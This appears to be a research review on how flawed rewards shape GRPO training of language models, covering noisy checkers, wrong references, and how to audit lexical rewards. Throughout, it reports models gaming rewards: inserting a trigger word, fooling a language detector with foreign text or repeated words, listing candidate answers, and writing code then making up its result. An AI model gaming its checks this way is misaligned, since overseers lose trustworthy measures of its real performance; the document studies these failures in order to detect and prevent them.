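In a small open experiment from 2026, a researcher used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The prompt asked for step-by-step working, with the final answer between two tags. The researcher compared three rules for deciding whether an output was correct. The first required the right number between the tags, the second required it to be the last number in the output, and the third accepted it anywhere in the output, much like a containment match.

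The researcher first tested the rules on 500 outputs from the untrained model, using Claude Haiku 4.5 to identify the answer each output actually gave, and then used each rule as the reward in one training run. In the table, precision is the share of accepted outputs that were correct, and recall is the share of correct outputs that the rule accepted. F1 combines the two, so here it measures the rule's verdicts rather than word overlap. The last two columns show the trained models' accuracy on 50 problems. In one, Claude graded the answer the model gave when it always picked the most likely next token. In the other, the last-number rule graded randomly sampled answers.

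| Rule used as the reward | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy, most likely answer | Accuracy, sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | – | – | 0.460 | 0.265 |
| Last number | 0.962 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.320 | 0.325 |
| Right number anywhere | 0.703 | 0.964 | 0.813 | 0.460 | 0.343 |
| Right number between tags | 0.957 | 0.314 | 0.473 | 0.480 | 0.282 |

The rule that graded most accurately produced the least accurate model on Claude's test. But the gap between 0.320 and 0.480 is only eight problems, with one run per reward, so it could be chance. On sampled answers, all three trained models beat the untrained one, and the model trained with the tag rule scored lowest of the three. The model trained with the last-number rule did not come first on either test, even though that rule also graded the sampled answers, which should have helped it.

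The researcher read the last-number model's outputs and found working much like the untrained model's, but with more small errors, such as a wrong multiplication. The researcher suggests that GRPO improved the model's typical sampled answer without preventing its single most likely answer from getting worse. That could happen with any of the three rewards, so it does not explain why the last-number reward did worst.

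The tag rule shows more clearly how a test on untrained outputs can mislead. Nearly all its errors were correct answers it rejected for lacking tags, which the model could avoid by writing the tags. During training, the share of outputs with tags rose from 42% to 89%, so the rule's F1 of 0.473 on untrained outputs soon became out of date. The reward also exaggerated the model's progress. The share of outputs that passed rose from 10% to 27%, but among outputs with tags it rose only from 24% to 30%.

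In another run, the reward depended only on whether the output had the tags. The share of outputs in the right format rose from 0.438 to 1.000, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Once every output has the tags, all the rewards in a group are equal, so GRPO has no signal that could restore the lost accuracy. This explains why accuracy stayed low, but not why most of the fall came in the first 20 steps, while the reward was still rising. The model may have learned to skip the working, which the reward did not require. When correctness made up 70% of the reward and format 30%, both accuracy and formatting improved.

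### Random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when a pass/fail scorer makes random errors. They describe the scorer by

J = share of correct outputs that pass − share of wrong outputs that pass

A perfect scorer has a J of 1, and one that passes outputs at random has a J of 0. Under GRPO, the average advantage of correct outputs exceeds that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive, training should make correct outputs more common.

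Suppose a model samples a very large group of answers to one question. Of these, 20% are correct, 4% are lists of candidates that include the reference, and the rest are plainly wrong. The lists count as wrong because they don't commit to one answer. The table shows the average advantages under four scorers.

| Scorer | J | Correct answers | All wrong answers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
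| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 0.50 | 1.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 0.50 | 0.82 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Containment | 0.95 | 1.78 | −0.44 | 1.78 |

Random errors weaken the signal without reversing it. A scorer that accepts half of the wrong answers at random sometimes rewards a list, but it rejects lists often enough that their average advantage is negative. Containment makes far fewer errors, but it accepts every list that includes the reference, so training reinforces these lists as strongly as correct answers. If the model comes to write only such lists, every output passes and J falls to 0, even though it started at 0.95.

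The table also suggests that random false negatives do less harm than random false positives when correct answers are rare. Both random scorers have a J of 0.50, but the one that rejects some correct answers leaves a bigger gap between correct and wrong answers. Its lead shrinks in small groups, because 43% of groups of eight would contain no passing answer.

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, with five runs for each type of error. Perfect rewards raised the share of problems solved from 12.8% to 20.8%. With J at 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives. With J at 0 it barely improved, and with J at −0.1 it ended up solving almost no problems. They link the difference between 16.0% and 14.6% to their formula for late training, but that formula predicts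 faster progress with false positives. The low starting accuracy is a better explanation, for the reason shown in the table.

Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that random errors only slow learning, so a model with enough training would end up as accurate as one trained on perfect rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes instead that errors lead training to a worse end point. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) attribute much of this disagreement to the training set-up. Rad and colleagues' prediction assumes unlimited training and no KL penalty. With a penalty, errors weaken the pull towards correct answers but not the pull towards the starting model, so training settles at a lower accuracy.

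Models can nevertheless learn from very unreliable rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% when no rewards were reversed, but a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

It also matters whether the errors affect whole groups or single outputs. If the software reverses every reward in a GRPO group, it exactly reverses the advantages. When this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

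(1 − 2p) × the correct advantage

so reversing 20% of groups leaves 60% of the signal. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, derive this result and found that an 8-billion-parameter model lost less than one point on a programming test at that rate, although the margin of error allows a loss of nearly three. Reversing single outputs did more damage. At a rate of 10%, the model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.900 without errors.

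### Wrong references

Lexical rewards seldom make random errors like these, which the software draws afresh each time. A wrong reference causes the same error whenever the question comes up. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems whose reference answers were all wrong. The references were mistakes the same model had made earlier, so it could easily reproduce them.

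Some earlier researchers had reported surprisingly good results from training on wrong references. Zhu and Kang checked the dataset behind one such result and found that 16.4% of its supposedly wrong answers were correct, often because the original checker had missed an equivalent form. With those removed, training on wrong references gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points below training on correct ones, no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. The more wrong references the data contained, the worse the model did and the shorter its outputs became.

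Real datasets can contain many such errors. Zhu and Kang examined 600 examples from BIRD, a collection of questions paired with database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Five models trained on the original examples were 5 to 12 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones. A better matching rule cannot fix these errors, because the reference itself is wrong.

### Errors a model can cause at will

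In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker for long sums with decimals. They trained two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. With the perfect checker, both models rose from about 20% accuracy to about 90%.

When the checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical notation, the models learned to avoid the notation and ended up about as accurate as with the perfect checker. They even adapted when it rejected every answer in English. The smaller model switched to Chinese, while the larger one kept writing English but added repeated words that made the language detector misidentify the text. Exact match causes similar false negatives when it rejects correct answers written as full sentences, and a model can usually learn to give a bare answer instead.

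False positives had more serious effects. One version of the checker accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. Within about 50 steps, it was accepting nearly every output, and accuracy stopped improving. This is a reasonable analogy for partial credit under token F1, although F1 still scores an exact answer higher than a near miss.

Other versions accepted any output that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report a final accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model added "Certainly" at the start and mostly kept its correct working, but when the word was "python", it wrote code it could not run and then made up a result.

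To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how much better or worse outputs with a given phrase scored, on average, than the model's other outputs under the perfect checker. They call this the phrase's conditional advantage. When a common phrase had a negative conditional advantage, rewarding it made accuracy collapse, because the phrase accompanied a bad way of solving the problem. When a common phrase had a positive conditional advantage, rewarding it usually made accuracy level off. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the model could exploit them.

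The checker's overall error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A checker that accepted close answers in only one direction, either too high or too low, made fewer errors at first than one that accepted both. But training on it gave worse results, apparently because it pushed the model's answers in that direction.

False positives are less dangerous when the model can't learn a general habit that triggers them. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs, using either the roughly three tests that came with each task or about a hundred extra ones. The original tests let through many wrong programs, which raised the training reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the model trained with the original tests solved only 0.2 percentage points fewer than the one trained with the extra tests, and the margin of error ruled out a difference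 of more than about 0.75 points.

The share of wrong programs among those that passed did not grow during training, and the untrained model was already writing similar wrong programs. Each error depended on a gap in one task's tests, so the model could not learn a trick that worked everywhere. Accidental containment matches, such as a "2" inside "25", may be similarly harmless. Listing candidates or copying a long passage works on almost any question, so a model could learn to do it everywhere. Zhang trained only small models, for at most 800 steps, and a larger model or one trained for longer might find more to exploit.

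### A reward has to distinguish between outputs

A scorer that ranks every pair of outputs correctly can still make training slow, because accuracy depends on the order of the scores and not on the distance between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training must be slow if the reward varies little among the outputs that a model is likely to write.

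In one set of experiments, a large reward model stood in for people's true preferences. Researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model separately on the true reward, on five less accurate reward models, and on a version of the true reward that ranked outputs the same way but with smaller differences between scores. This last reward was always right about which output was better, but it improved the model much more slowly than the less accurate rewards did. During the first passes through the data, one of the inaccurate rewards worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the inaccurate rewards stopped helping sooner, and some eventually made the outputs worse.

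The table shows how well different properties of a reward predicted the true improvement after one pass through the data.

| Property of the reward | Correlation with true improvement |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on a standard set of outputs | −0.51 |
| Accuracy on the model's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Variance on the model's own outputs | 0.83 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

These correlations come from only a handful of rewards, including the compressed one, which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but to improve models slowly, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful. Variance and accuracy together predicted improvement better than either did alone. Razin and colleagues also found that the best reward differed between language models, since a scorer may separate one model's outputs well but give another's nearly equal scores.

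GRPO partly solves the problem of small differences, because it divides by the standard deviation. It cannot create a difference where there is none. Bay and Yearick show that with a pass/fail reward, the update is proportional to

√(k × (G − k)) / G

where k of the G outputs pass. For a group of eight, this factor is 0.5 if four pass, 0.33 if one passes and 0 if none do. The other factor in the update is the contrast between the outputs that passed and those that failed.

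A reward needs to vary across the model's own outputs for reasons connected with the task. Token F1 probably helped Jayadas and colleagues' very small search agent by giving different scores to answers that exact match scored equally. But differences in ROUGE-L between two good chatbot answers mostly reflect wording.

### How to audit a lexical reward

Zhang's study suggests a low-compute check to run before training. He sampled 16 programs for each task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the amount of reward that wrong programs later earned on each task. For a lexical reward, a developer could similarly sample answers and compare the metric's results with those of an LLM judge that is given the reference. People should then check some of the disagreements, along with a sample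 of the references themselves.

Reporting false positives and false negatives separately is better than giving one accuracy figure, which is not very informative when correct answers are rare. The developer can also score deliberately bad outputs, such as an empty answer, a list of ten candidates, a copied search result and "I don't know". Any that score well are shortcuts the model could learn in training, even if they never appear in a small sample from the untrained model.

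The same comparison has to continue during training, because the error rates can change as the model's outputs change. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both kinds of error on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training, and tracking an independent measure of correctness alongside the reward. The independent grader should preferably come from a different family of models, so that it is less likely to share the reward's biases. Several simpler measures need no grader, and TikTok's engineers made some of them a condition for using a new version of their query rewriter.

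| What to track | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and independent grade | The reward rises but the grade does not | Reward hacking, or a change of format |
| Output length | Steady growth, or many outputs at the limit | Padding or copying |
| Share of outputs with an answer | A fall | Answer avoidance or endless reasoning |
| Number of candidates per answer | A rise | Hedged enumeration |
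| Share of outputs with the same opening or word | A rapid rise | A habit that the reward happens to favour |
| Share of groups with equal rewards | Most groups | Questions too hard or too easy, or a shortcut that always passes |

The share of outputs that contain an answer is worth reporting separately, because a reward can look good even when few outputs contain one. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), a separate network scored each step of a model's mathematical reasoning, and those scores were the only reward. The model almost stopped giving final answers, and its accuracy fell to 4.3%. Adding a reward for correct final answers did not prevent the collapse.

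Counting candidates takes slightly more work than measuring length, because software or an LLM judge has to extract them from each answer. Gan and colleagues' grader did something similar when it labeled answers "hedged."

A comparison run that rewards only correct formatting can show how much of an improvement comes from learning to format answers. Repeating the main run with different random seeds shows whether the result is stable. Reporting the final checkpoint as well as the best one also helps, since the best one alone can hide a collapse.

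If the audit finds a shortcut, occasionally using a more accurate grader may not remove it. Egashira and colleagues tried switching to the perfect checker at regular intervals. When the faulty checker had only caused a plateau, using the perfect checker one step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. When it had caused a collapse, they needed the perfect checker every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct answers. To get rid of the habit, a developer would probably have to change the reward so that it no longer favors the shortcut.
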